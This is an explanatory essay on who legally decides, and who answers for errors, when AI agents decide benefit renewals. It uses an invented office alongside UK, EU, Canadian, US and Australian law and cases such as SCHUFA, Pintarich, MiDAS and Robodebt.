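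Rojas and Saini are right that a person who has no time to read the file adds little protection. But an office that doesn't count careful review as a cost of using the agent will overstate what the agent saves. If the invented office lost two of its six reviewers, it could keep reading 1,200 files a month at 26 minutes each, or keep spending 39 minutes on each file and read only 800. Dropping the 400 randomly chosen files would leave the office with no estimate of how many errors pass through unflagged, even though that may seem the easiest cut to make.

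## Who has made the decision in law

In the invented benefits office, the agent decides 10,000 renewals each month and officials read 1,200 of them. A minister might call this a computer-assisted human process. The description matters because people in Britain and the EU have extra rights when a decision about them is *solely automated*, meaning that no person had a meaningful part in it. EU law also forbids such decisions unless an exception applies.

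### Whether a sample makes the process human

The argument against the minister is short:

1. A decision is human only if someone with authority considered that case before it took effect.
2. A sample reaches only some of the cases.
3. So the rest are solely automated, unless someone considered them for another reason, such as a flag.

The second premise is true of any sample. The invented office's position is weaker than the argument implies, because its reviewers read the 400 sampled files only after the decisions have taken effect. If someone has to consider each case before then, those 400 decisions are solely automated too.

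One objection is that an official who adopts a rule decides every case under it. If the head of the office orders that everyone with an income below 1,200 a month keeps the award, she has decided all those cases in advance, and a computer that applies the order decides nothing. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's information regulator, accepts a version of this. Under the guidance, a human has made the decision when a business chooses which payment cards to take and its system rejects the others.

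This works when the rule settles the outcome, as it does with payment cards, but less well for the caterer's shift worker, whose income was above the limit over three months and below it over twelve. The rule calls for "a period that reflects usual earnings", and the agent, rather than anyone at the office, chose three months. The head of the office had decided to let an agent choose, which is closer to delegating a decision than to making one. If a caseworker had applied the same rule, nobody would say that her boss had decided the case.

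Even when a rule is precise, the agent still has to determine the facts. When it reads a four-weekly payslip as monthly, it applies the right income limit, which an official set, to a wrong income figure that no official chose.

English public law allows a public body with discretion to adopt a policy, but the body must stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, as the House of Lords held in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The rule-maker's claim to have decided every case is therefore strongest where the law leaves no choice and the facts are certain, and an office would have little need for an AI agent in those cases.

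Since the *Carltona* case in 1943, English courts have treated a civil servant's decision as the minister's own, even if the minister never hears of it. It is far from clear that this principle extends to software. If it did, or if a statute had the same effect, all 10,000 renewals would legally be the office's decisions, even though its staff had considered only some of them. That alone wouldn't satisfy data protection law, where the test is whether a person took part in the decision.

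### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept the EU's data protection regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), after Brexit and has since amended it. In the British version, known as the UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the regulator sees this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles don't apply to decisions made before they took effect.

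Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The rules cover only significant decisions, which have a legal effect on someone or affect them to a similar degree. Favourable decisions can be significant, and the regulator's examples include both approving and refusing a benefit. An office that sent only refusals for human review, as Medicare's WISeR programme does, would therefore still make solely automated decisions when it approved claims. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), cover only decisions with adverse effects.

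Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records. An office can base a solely automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law requires or authorises the decision. In the last two cases there must also be a substantial public interest. The restriction would affect an agent that decided disability benefits. It could also affect the invented office, because a payslip may have a line for union dues, and union membership counts as sensitive data. The office should make sure the agent doesn't use that line.

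Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The office must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let her comment on it
- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest it

Under Article 22D, ministers can add to these safeguards and, with Parliament's approval, specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to declare that reviewing a sample is enough, at least for some kinds of decision, so the premise that someone must consider each case is less secure in law than it may be in philosophy.

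### What the regulator counts as meaningful

The articles don't explain "meaningful", so the regulator's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 does much of the work. According to ICO, a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
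- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria every time she makes a decision about someone. The regulator says ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient", because some decisions won't be checked. The same reason applies, even if an office wouldn't call its sampling ad hoc, to a carefully drawn random sample, which also leaves most decisions unchecked.

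The human involvement has to come before the office applies the decision to the person. Designing or building the system doesn't count, because that happens long before anyone knows whose case it will be. This limits the payment-card example, where the regulator accepts that a human can decide through a simple rule. The regulator doesn't accept that people who built a system to evaluate cases have decided those cases. The draft is less clear about an income test that only involves arithmetic, because the program applies a rule set by a human but also determines whether someone can pay the rent.

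Agents raise a further problem because they make several choices in each case. In October 2026 the regulator asked for evidence on how organisations use them. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, and that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions won't necessarily be meaningful. Suppose the invented office flags a renewal because the claimant's sister sleeps on the sofa. The reviewer decides whether they share a household but never looks at the income figure the agent chose. The award depends on both, so the office may struggle to show that the reviewer's involvement was enough.

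The regulator had not published the final guidance by mid-November 2026. Its consultation closed on 29 May, and a law firm's article, Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, gave summer 2026 as the expected publication date. The regulator's own schedule, ICO's *Technology*, lists it for "Winter 2026", and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as forthcoming. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

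Even the final guidance won't bind a court. Courts will have to take into account a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) announced that the regulator also plans guidance on AI agents for spring 2027. An office that designs its review process now should allow for changes in the details, though the statute already requires meaningful human involvement.

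### The 800, the 400 and the 8,800

If the invented office were in Britain, the draft would probably divide its renewals like this:

| Renewals a month | Did a person consider the case before effect? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| 800 flagged | Yes | Human, if the reviewer meets the criteria |
| 400 sampled | No, only afterwards | Solely automated |
| 8,800 untouched | No | Solely automated |

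So 92% of the renewals would be solely automated, including the 400 sampled renewals that an official reads in full. If the office held those 400 until someone had reviewed them, they could become human decisions, but the other 8,800 would still be solely automated, and 400 more claimants would have to wait.

Some of the 800 flagged renewals could also count as solely automated. The reviewers have 39 minutes per file and override a quarter of the agent's outcomes, which is fair evidence that they use their authority. But a reviewer who clicked "confirm" without opening the payslips would not have taken the underlying data into account, and that decision could still be treated as solely automated. The office should record what each reviewer does, as the regulator advises.

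The sample still has a legal use. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, distinguishes the role of human review in determining whether a decision is solely automated from its role as a compliance task under data protection law. The 400 sampled reviews do not affect whether a decision is solely automated, but they can help with compliance, because an office that measures its error rate is better able to show that it handles claimants' data accurately and fairly.

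Random sample checks don't replace the safeguards in Article 22C. Human intervention has to be available to the claimant when she wants it, but the office chooses the sampled files by chance, and she may never know that someone read hers. The law-enforcement rules support the distinction between making a decision and reviewing it. They let an authority omit the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if it promptly reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement. The later review makes up for the missing safeguards, but the original decision remains solely automated.

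The invented office would need far less staff time to admit that most of its decisions are automated than to have people make them. At 39 minutes a file, reading the other 9,200 renewals before they took effect would take about 5,980 hours a month, or 46 reviewers. If the office instead gave those claimants the safeguards for automated decisions and 2% asked for a human review, the 184 extra reviews would take about 120 hours a month, slightly less than one reviewer's monthly hours. The office already has an appeals process, so it would mainly have to tell claimants that an agent had decided, invite their comments and make it easy to reach a person.

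If the six existing reviewers had to approve all 10,000 renewals, as an agency would be tempted to require, they would have less than five minutes for each, about as long as the lawyers at the Los Angeles court spend on a debt case. Every decision would have a human author on paper, but claimants might lose the safeguards and get only a reviewer's signature in return.

Organisations already have a reason to emphasise human involvement when they describe their systems. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many label their tools "decision support" because automated decision-making, by definition, lacks meaningful human involvement. It cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. The invented office could truthfully say that it checks its AI's outputs, even though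 nobody reads 88% of its renewals.

### Oregon's acceptance of sampling

The US state of Oregon appears to have taken the opposite position. Its *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), issued on 16 June, says that sampling "may constitute sufficient human review" for repetitive processes such as text recognition, in which software turns scanned pages into text. In general, Oregon requires a responsible person to confirm that the output is correct and fit for use before release. That person should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me".

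The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Oregon's advice on sampling accompanies an example of low-risk internal work that doesn't affect anyone's rights, and the state requires more detailed review arrangements for higher-risk uses. Oregon also asks whether staff have checked an output well enough to use it, while the British regulator asks whether a person took part in a decision about someone. If a state agency scans 50,000 old forms for its archive, no claimant is waiting for an answer, and checking 500 at random is a sensible way to find out how good the scans are.

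The difficulty comes when the text feeds into a decision. Reading a payslip is text recognition, but in the invented office the agent also turned four-weekly pay into monthly pay at this step. An office could sample the reading step as routine processing and treat the rest of the renewal as arithmetic, so nobody would ever review a decision. Following the British regulator's advice to assess the whole workflow would prevent this. An office following Oregon's guidance could also avoid it by classifying the reading step according to what depends on it.

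### The EU's ban and its exceptions

In the EU, the original Article 22 of the GDPR still applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the EU's highest court reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The contract and consent exceptions don't suit a benefits office well, because a benefit is a legal entitlement rather than a contract, and a claimant who needs the money for rent can't easily refuse consent.

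A public office would therefore normally need a law that authorises automation and protects the people affected. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (May 2026) notes that the EU, unlike Britain, had not loosened its rules, but that some member states had authorised automated decisions in certain circumstances.

In Germany, for example, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act only if legislation permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for its own judgement. Separate provisions allow tax and social security authorities to automate decisions when there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The law requires tax offices to check a random sample of assessments as a control on the automation, but it still treats the assessments outside the sample as automated decisions.

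The leading judgment on human involvement concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely a person was to repay, and a lender refused the person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and the lender had made the decision. The German court hearing the case found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, and it referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because SCHUFA knew how the score worked but would have had no decision to explain.

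After SCHUFA, an office can't assume that a decision is human just because a person is at the end of the process. If the invented office's reviewers confirmed nearly all of the agent's proposals, a claimant could argue that the agent had made the real decisions. The override rate alone wouldn't settle whether it had, so the office would need other evidence that its reviewers think for themselves, such as the share of planted errors they catch. The judgment doesn't bind British courts, but the British criteria support the same conclusion.

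In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber for breaking the ban. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts, sometimes permanently, over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the authority found no meaningful human involvement. The case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, and that no court has made a final decision.

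### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

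Neither article generally requires someone to approve every outcome. Article 14 does so only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators evidently could have required review of each benefits case too, but chose not to. An office has to satisfy both the AI Act and the GDPR, but it could therefore plausibly meet its duties under the AI Act with flags, a random sample and a stop button while 92% of its renewals remained solely automated under the GDPR.

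For benefits systems, the postponement described earlier also delays Articles 14 and 26, until December 2027 at the earliest. The GDPR's ban already applies.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's rules depend on how much harm a decision could do. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire that determines its system's impact level, from I to IV. At levels I and II, where the effects are at most moderate and probably reversible, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, so a department can't avoid it by having someone approve the system's decisions.

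Sampling makes no difference to this requirement. If the invented office's system were at level II, the agent could decide all 10,000 renewals, and at level III a person would have to decide every one. The assessment could put the system at either level, because the agent makes both easily reversed renewals and terminations that may cost a tenant her home. An office that wanted to avoid hiring 46 reviewers would have a strong reason to emphasise the easy cases in the questionnaire. It could instead let the agent renew awards and leave every termination to a person, which seems the better way to use the directive.

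The main document for US federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly important effect. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the people who use them, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give those affected a human review and a chance to appeal. Senior officials can waive these requirements.

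The memorandum doesn't require a person to consider each case or set a share of cases to review. The invented office's combination of flags, sampling and appeals might therefore be allowed, if officials judged the oversight suitable. The duties still apply when a person signs the decision, because AI can still be its principal basis. This is sensible, but "principal basis" is open to interpretation, and agencies have already removed the higher-risk label from some tools on the ground that AI output wasn't the principal basis for decisions.

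### Whether a computer's letter is a decision in Australia

An Australian court has questioned an assumption behind all these rules, that when a computer produces an outcome, someone or something has made a decision. In 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich, who owed tax and a large amount of interest, received a letter from the tax office offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. An official had entered details into a computer system that generated the letter from a template, and he had not read it before it went out.

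In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had never concluded that Pintarich could keep the interest, so there was no decision for him to rely on. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

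Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the law's idea of a decision has to keep up with technology because complex decisions made without human mental processes were becoming ordinary. Kerr also thought it unfair to let an authority disown what looks in every way like its decision because of what an official privately had in mind. This seems the stronger view for letters that people act on, since Pintarich had no way of knowing what the official had read.

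Nobody at the invented office reaches a mental conclusion about the 9,200 unflagged renewals, so under the majority's test the office might argue that a mistaken renewal was never a decision, and a claimant might find that she had nothing to appeal. But the case concerned a letter that didn't match an official's intentions, not a system that a law had authorised to decide. The British approach is better for claimants, since they gain additional rights when no human has considered their case, instead of being left without a decision to contest.

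### The power to automate

Australia's parliament can avoid the *Pintarich* problem by legislating. Its social security legislation allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. This legal fiction is useful because it gives a claimant a decision she can challenge and an authority to bring the challenge against, even though nobody considered her case.

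The legal fiction is harder to defend when the decision needs judgement. A 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme provides for automated "evaluative determinations". Unlike calculating a payment from a known income, evaluating how much support a disabled person needs is the kind of task on which two competent assessors could disagree. Parliament can make the computer's evaluation count as an official's, but that doesn't give it the judgement people expect from an official. Germany's general rule would not permit automation where an authority has room for judgement. A stronger argument for the bill would be that software treats similar people more consistently than assessors do. But that consistency is only good if the evaluations are right, and people would still need access to someone who can change them.

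In Australia's aged-care system, assessors used a tool to determine older people's support and could not override the result. Even if an assessor met someone who couldn't manage the stairs and knew the result was wrong, it had to stand. Under the British draft, a person who only enters data for a system to decide isn't meaningfully involved. By that standard, the Australian decisions would have been solely automated even if a human assessor had worked on every case.

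The Australian disputes concern different programmes, each with its own legislation. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is leading a federal government move to regulate automated decisions. A general law could set rules, common to all programmes, on which decisions agencies may automate and whether an official must be able to change the result.

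## Who answers for an agent's decisions and puts errors right

When a statute treats a computer's decision as the department head's own, a claimant knows whose decision to appeal. But she may not learn who has to explain a mistake. Her appeal also corrects only her own case, even if the same fault affected hundreds of others.

### What accountability means

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister who has to answer a parliamentary committee and could lose the job over the answers meets this definition, but an office that posts a page about its commitment to responsible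 AI and takes no questions does not.

An agent can't be the actor in such a relation because, although it can generate an explanation on request, nobody can discipline it. Switching it off protects future claimants, but it doesn't make anyone answer to the people whose cases it has already got wrong.

Accountability is also different from causing harm. An agency head can be accountable for a wrong decision that a software update caused.

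Legal liability is a duty to pay damages or make good a loss in some other way, and it needn't come with an explanation. A government can settle a lawsuit for a large sum without admitting anything. An office may also admit a mistake but owe nothing for it in law, which leaves claimants dependent on payments the agency makes at its discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) found serious faults in how Australian agencies handle remedies for their own errors.

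A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm particular people. It exists before anything goes wrong, and breaching it can make an office liable. Courts are often reluctant to find that a benefits authority owes this duty to each claimant, so an office can be fully accountable for an error without being held liable for it.

### A wrongful termination that nobody saw

On 1 September, the supplier of the invented office's agent installs a new version of the model, as the contract allows, and mentions it in a newsletter. The new version reads some dates in the American order, so it misreads a cleaner's payslip dated 05/09, for 5 September, as one from 9 May. The office accepts only payslips from the last three months, so the agent treats her as having given no current proof of income and sets her award to zero.

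The office normally flags every award that ends. But the new version records this outcome as "renewed, amount 0", and the flag rule checks for the word "ended". Her case isn't flagged, the random sample happens to miss it, and she stops receiving the money.

| Who | Answers to | Has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Her manager | Nothing here, because the file never reached her |
| Accountable official | Agency head, auditors | Why nobody retested the agent, and why the flag depended on one word |
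| Supplier | The office, under the contract | What it changed, what warning it gave and what its own tests found |
| Agency head | Minister, courts, ombudsman | Why the contract allowed such updates, and whether the official could refuse one |
| Minister | Parliament | Why an agent may stop payments unseen, and whether past claims about human oversight were true |

Blaming one of these people doesn't reduce the blame on the others. Even if the supplier was careless, the official still has to explain why the office couldn't notice the mistake. The cleaner should only have to deal with the office, because she didn't choose the supplier and has no contract with it. A change the supplier made to the software may explain the mistake, but the office still has a duty to correct it.

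Small changes to the story would shift the responsibility. If the official had asked to postpone the update and the agency head had refused, the head would have much more to explain. If the file had reached a reviewer who confirmed it without opening the payslip, she would have to explain why. She might answer that she had ten minutes per file, and then whoever set her workload would have to explain that limit.

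### Why the nearest person gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human operator closest to it, even if that person controlled little of what happened. She says the operator protects the system and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

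One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators misjudged the situation, and many accounts stressed their errors. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that years of automated flight had given them little chance to practise.

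Reviewers of agents' decisions are in a similar position. They see only the few files that software has chosen for them, often with the agent's answer already on the screen, and their names are on the record. After a scandal, an agency can more easily retrain its reviewers than admit that it bought the wrong system.

Elish's case histories show how an operator can be blamed, but not how often this happens. Sometimes the operator deserves the blame. A reviewer who has 39 minutes per file and confirms 30 files without opening any of them has failed at her job, regardless of who built the agent. A fair investigation would first establish what time, information and authority she had, then judge her on what she could have done with them.

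### What a named owner can and can't cure

Agencies usually respond to these worries by naming an owner for each system. This solves a real problem, because the supplier, the security team, the lawyers who wrote the rule and the staff who set the flags each did a small part of the work, and each may honestly tell an investigator that it was someone else's job. The owner has to collect their answers and then answer for the system herself.

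But naming an official as the decision-maker doesn't give her control over the result, as Australia's aged-care system shows. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that officials called assessment delegates decide which level of home support an older person gets, while an algorithm sets that level in practice. Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports from a Senate hearing that the decision to remove assessors' power to override the tool was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

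The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigated the system after complaints rose. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Anderson found that the department hadn't known what kind of legal framework it was supposed to set up, and may still not understand important parts of the one it has. If so, the people in charge couldn't explain the system, which is a worse failure than the lack of an override.

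Australian drafting practice places legal responsibility much higher up. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) says that a law letting a computer make decisions must give ultimate responsibility to the holder of a named position, usually the minister, the head of the department or the chief executive. The note is drafting advice rather than official policy. This approach protects junior staff, but the person legally responsible may be so far from the system that they first learn of a fault from the press. The agency should therefore also make someone who works closely with the system responsible for fixing faults.

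In the invented office, that owner should be able to pause the agent, refuse an update, read the logs and call in staff to search old cases. Without these powers, her role would mostly be to take the blame for errors she couldn't prevent or find.

### Permissions, escalation and logs

Australia and Canada now expect a human owner for each agent. The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI requires agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agents. Most of the detail is optional, including advice to define who is accountable for data passing to and from outside systems. The addendum also calls for documented escalation paths, so staff know whom to tell when they see something odd, and for ways to intervene before irreversible or high-risk actions.

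The Government of Canada says each agent needs a deputy owner to cover absences. If the owner leaves, the department should pause or deactivate the agent unless someone else explicitly takes it over. Otherwise, an agent could easily keep deciding cases for months after the only person who understood it has changed jobs.

Under the Canadian guide, an agent should also be limited to reading and drafting by default, and should get the power to change a record only for the step that needs it. In the cleaner's case, this would work better than a flag. If the payment system blocked any change of an award to zero without an official's approval, the agent's word for the outcome wouldn't matter.

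Under the guide, departments should log every action the agent takes, using a system the agent can't change. The log should record the tools used, the time, the outcome and any approvals. Departments should keep the exact values the agent passed to a tool only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires it. A benefits office would usually have good reason to keep them. If the log left out the date the agent passed to a tool, an investigator might see that the agent had checked the payslip but not that it had read September as May.

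Departments should also reassess an agent when its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or when the law changes. The guide's list omits a new model version, the change that harmed the cleaner. The guide warns elsewhere that quality can drift as configurations change, but an office working only from the list could miss that warning.

Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide to agents for enterprises. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists its four steps: assess the risks and limit the agents' powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and promote responsibility among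 end users through transparency and training. The second step is realistic, because nobody can attend to every action an agent takes. The fourth needs care in a public office, because training gives the office another reason to blame reviewers if they don't have time to use what they learned.

Such measures have to keep working after launch, which is hard for organisations that control technology mainly by approving it. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) conducted a short research review and interviewed civil servants. They found that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and one-off approvals, while agents need continuous supervision as part of daily operations. Interviews like these can identify likely problems but can't measure how common they are.

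The cleaner's case shows why one-off approvals work badly for agents. A privacy officer who approved the agent in March approved a version that no longer existed in September. She would have checked only privacy, and the security team only security, so neither would have asked whether a date format could stop someone's money. The office could instead tie its approval to a version number, so that any new version would have to pass a test on several hundred labelled files before it decided a real case.

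The law can also change while the software stays the same. In 2022 Australia began requiring officials to exercise discretion before cancelling some jobseekers' income support. AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the Ombudsman found the department hadn't made its processes and computer systems comply, so the automated system unlawfully skipped that step. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the system's most severe penalties would resume in late October, after more than two years' suspension. The department pointed to IT changes, better guidance and training. Advocates replied that it hadn't shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

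### Finding everyone with the same error

A *look-back* is a search through past decisions for other people affected by an error found in review. An odd judgement call by one official may not need a look-back. If the cause is the software, the data or the wording of a rule, the same error has probably happened elsewhere, and the office should search without waiting for complaints.

Suppose the date fault affects 46 unflagged renewals in September. The random sample of 400 would contain about two of them on average and would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer finds one in October, after the agent has made the same mistake in another 46 cases.

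The office should first stop the agent from setting any more awards to zero. It can then use the logs to find when the fault began, which was 1 September, before the reviewer noticed it. A search for every renewal since then with an amount of zero and an ambiguous payslip date returns 130 files. Reading them takes about 85 hours, or two thirds of one reviewer's month, and costs 13,000 at the earlier price of 100 a review. Officials find 92 wrongful terminations. At 2,000 each, the harm is up to 184,000, much of which the office can still limit or repair.

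The search might be too narrow, since a misread date could also have reduced an award without ending it. The office could check 300 random renewals that the search left out. But even if none had a misread date, by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 180 people. It would be better to have the old version of the agent reread the dates in all 18,400 unflagged renewals from the two months and compare its readings with the new version's. Officials would then need to open only the files where the two readings differed.

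The office should restore all 92 awards and pay the arrears without asking anyone to apply. Its notice to claimants should admit the mistake, explain it and tell them how to claim for losses such as late-rent charges. Staff should also delete any note that a claimant failed to provide evidence, because an official or another agent might count it against them next year.

Past decisions also need checking for errors in the claimant's favour, but the office does not always have to reclaim the overpayment. If the agent misread a four-weekly payslip and paid someone 40 a month too much, she may well have spent the money in good faith. The office can correct future payments and, where the law allows, waive the debt.

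### What happened when people had to appeal

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that searched claims for signs of fraud. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks in that quarter. When the figures didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could issue a finding of fraud if she didn't answer within days. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, and the state could take wages and tax refunds to collect the penalty. Many notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work, so the time to appeal could run out before they knew of the accusation.

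The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without staff involvement, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false, or 70%. The cases with staff involvement may have differed in other ways, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate is strong evidence that having a person somewhere in the process was not enough to prevent false findings.

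Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages over the affair, and the state agreed that year to pay $20 million. By then, some of those affected had gone bankrupt.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a similar shortcut. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, averaging would give her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. She would then get a letter and have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

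Eltham's *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster* describes the case of Rosemary Gay, a retired bookkeeper who received a bill for more than A$64,000 in 2016. Gay had kept every payslip and knew the amount was arithmetically impossible. After months of phone calls and documents, the bill fell to A$6,680. Another reassessment cut it to A$120, and four years after the first letter, the government admitted that Gay owed nothing.

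Most people don't keep detailed records. According to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, the letters didn't explain how the system had calculated the debt, mention that it might be wrong, or give the compliance helpline number, and many people paid out of fear.

Those who did appeal could win without helping anyone else. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted these defeats rather than appeal to a higher forum, where a loss would have been harder to ignore, and kept sending letters based on averaging. It treated one legal error, repeated hundreds of thousands of times, as a series of separate disputes. Checking other debts for the same error after the first such ruling would have stopped most of the scheme.

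The government did not concede a test case in the Federal Court until November 2019. In 2021 the court found that Robodebt had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The A$1.8 billion settlement that Moynihan cites in *Robodebt* was mostly refunds and cancelled debts, not compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.77 billion, but Clarke estimates that it had a net cost of about A$3 billion, and that it continued for three years after there was ample evidence that it was misconceived.

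Holding individuals to account took longer still. The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in July 2023. According to Next INpact's *Australie : la commission royale étrille les responsables du système de robot-dette*, it found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister when the scheme was designed and later prime minister, had failed to ensure that the cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was legal. Morrison rejected the findings. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred some people to other bodies for investigation, partly "as a means of holding individuals to account", according to its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials and none by four others, according to BTW Media.

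Neither MiDAS nor Robodebt was an AI agent, and the averaging was simple enough that a bookkeeper could show it was wrong. An agent's errors might be less uniform and harder to find by searching for a single formula. Good logs are therefore more important, because an office that can't reconstruct the cause of an error can't tell who else was affected.

### Courts, ombudsmen, auditors and registers

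An agency often reviews its past decisions only when someone outside forces it to. A court can issue a binding order, but only after someone sues. Claimants with small losses rarely sue alone, and Robodebt's victims needed class actions to get compensation.

An ombudsman can investigate a whole system in response to complaints but usually can't order a remedy. In the aged-care case, the Ombudsman made ten recommendations in a report of 26 October 2026, including changing the law to let assessors override the algorithm. Ministers promised to consider the report, and they expect to release an independent review in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that a new review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January.

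SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint in the report, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The Ombudsman criticised the department for making too little use of such complaints to detect faults. The investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound, so it can't show how many people got too little support. The Ombudsman recommended an independent clinical assessment, which would be needed to establish that number.

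Auditors can start work without a complaint. The Australian National Audit Office's *Management of automated decision-making* proposes an audit of how Services Australia, which pays most benefits, manages automated decisions. Auditors could draw their own random sample of an agent's decisions and label them again, which would test both the agent and its reviewers.

None of these bodies can easily examine a system they don't know about. In October 2025 Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that only four disclosed automating decisions in the information they must publish about their operations. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten didn't mention them.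 None had published a policy on automated decisions.

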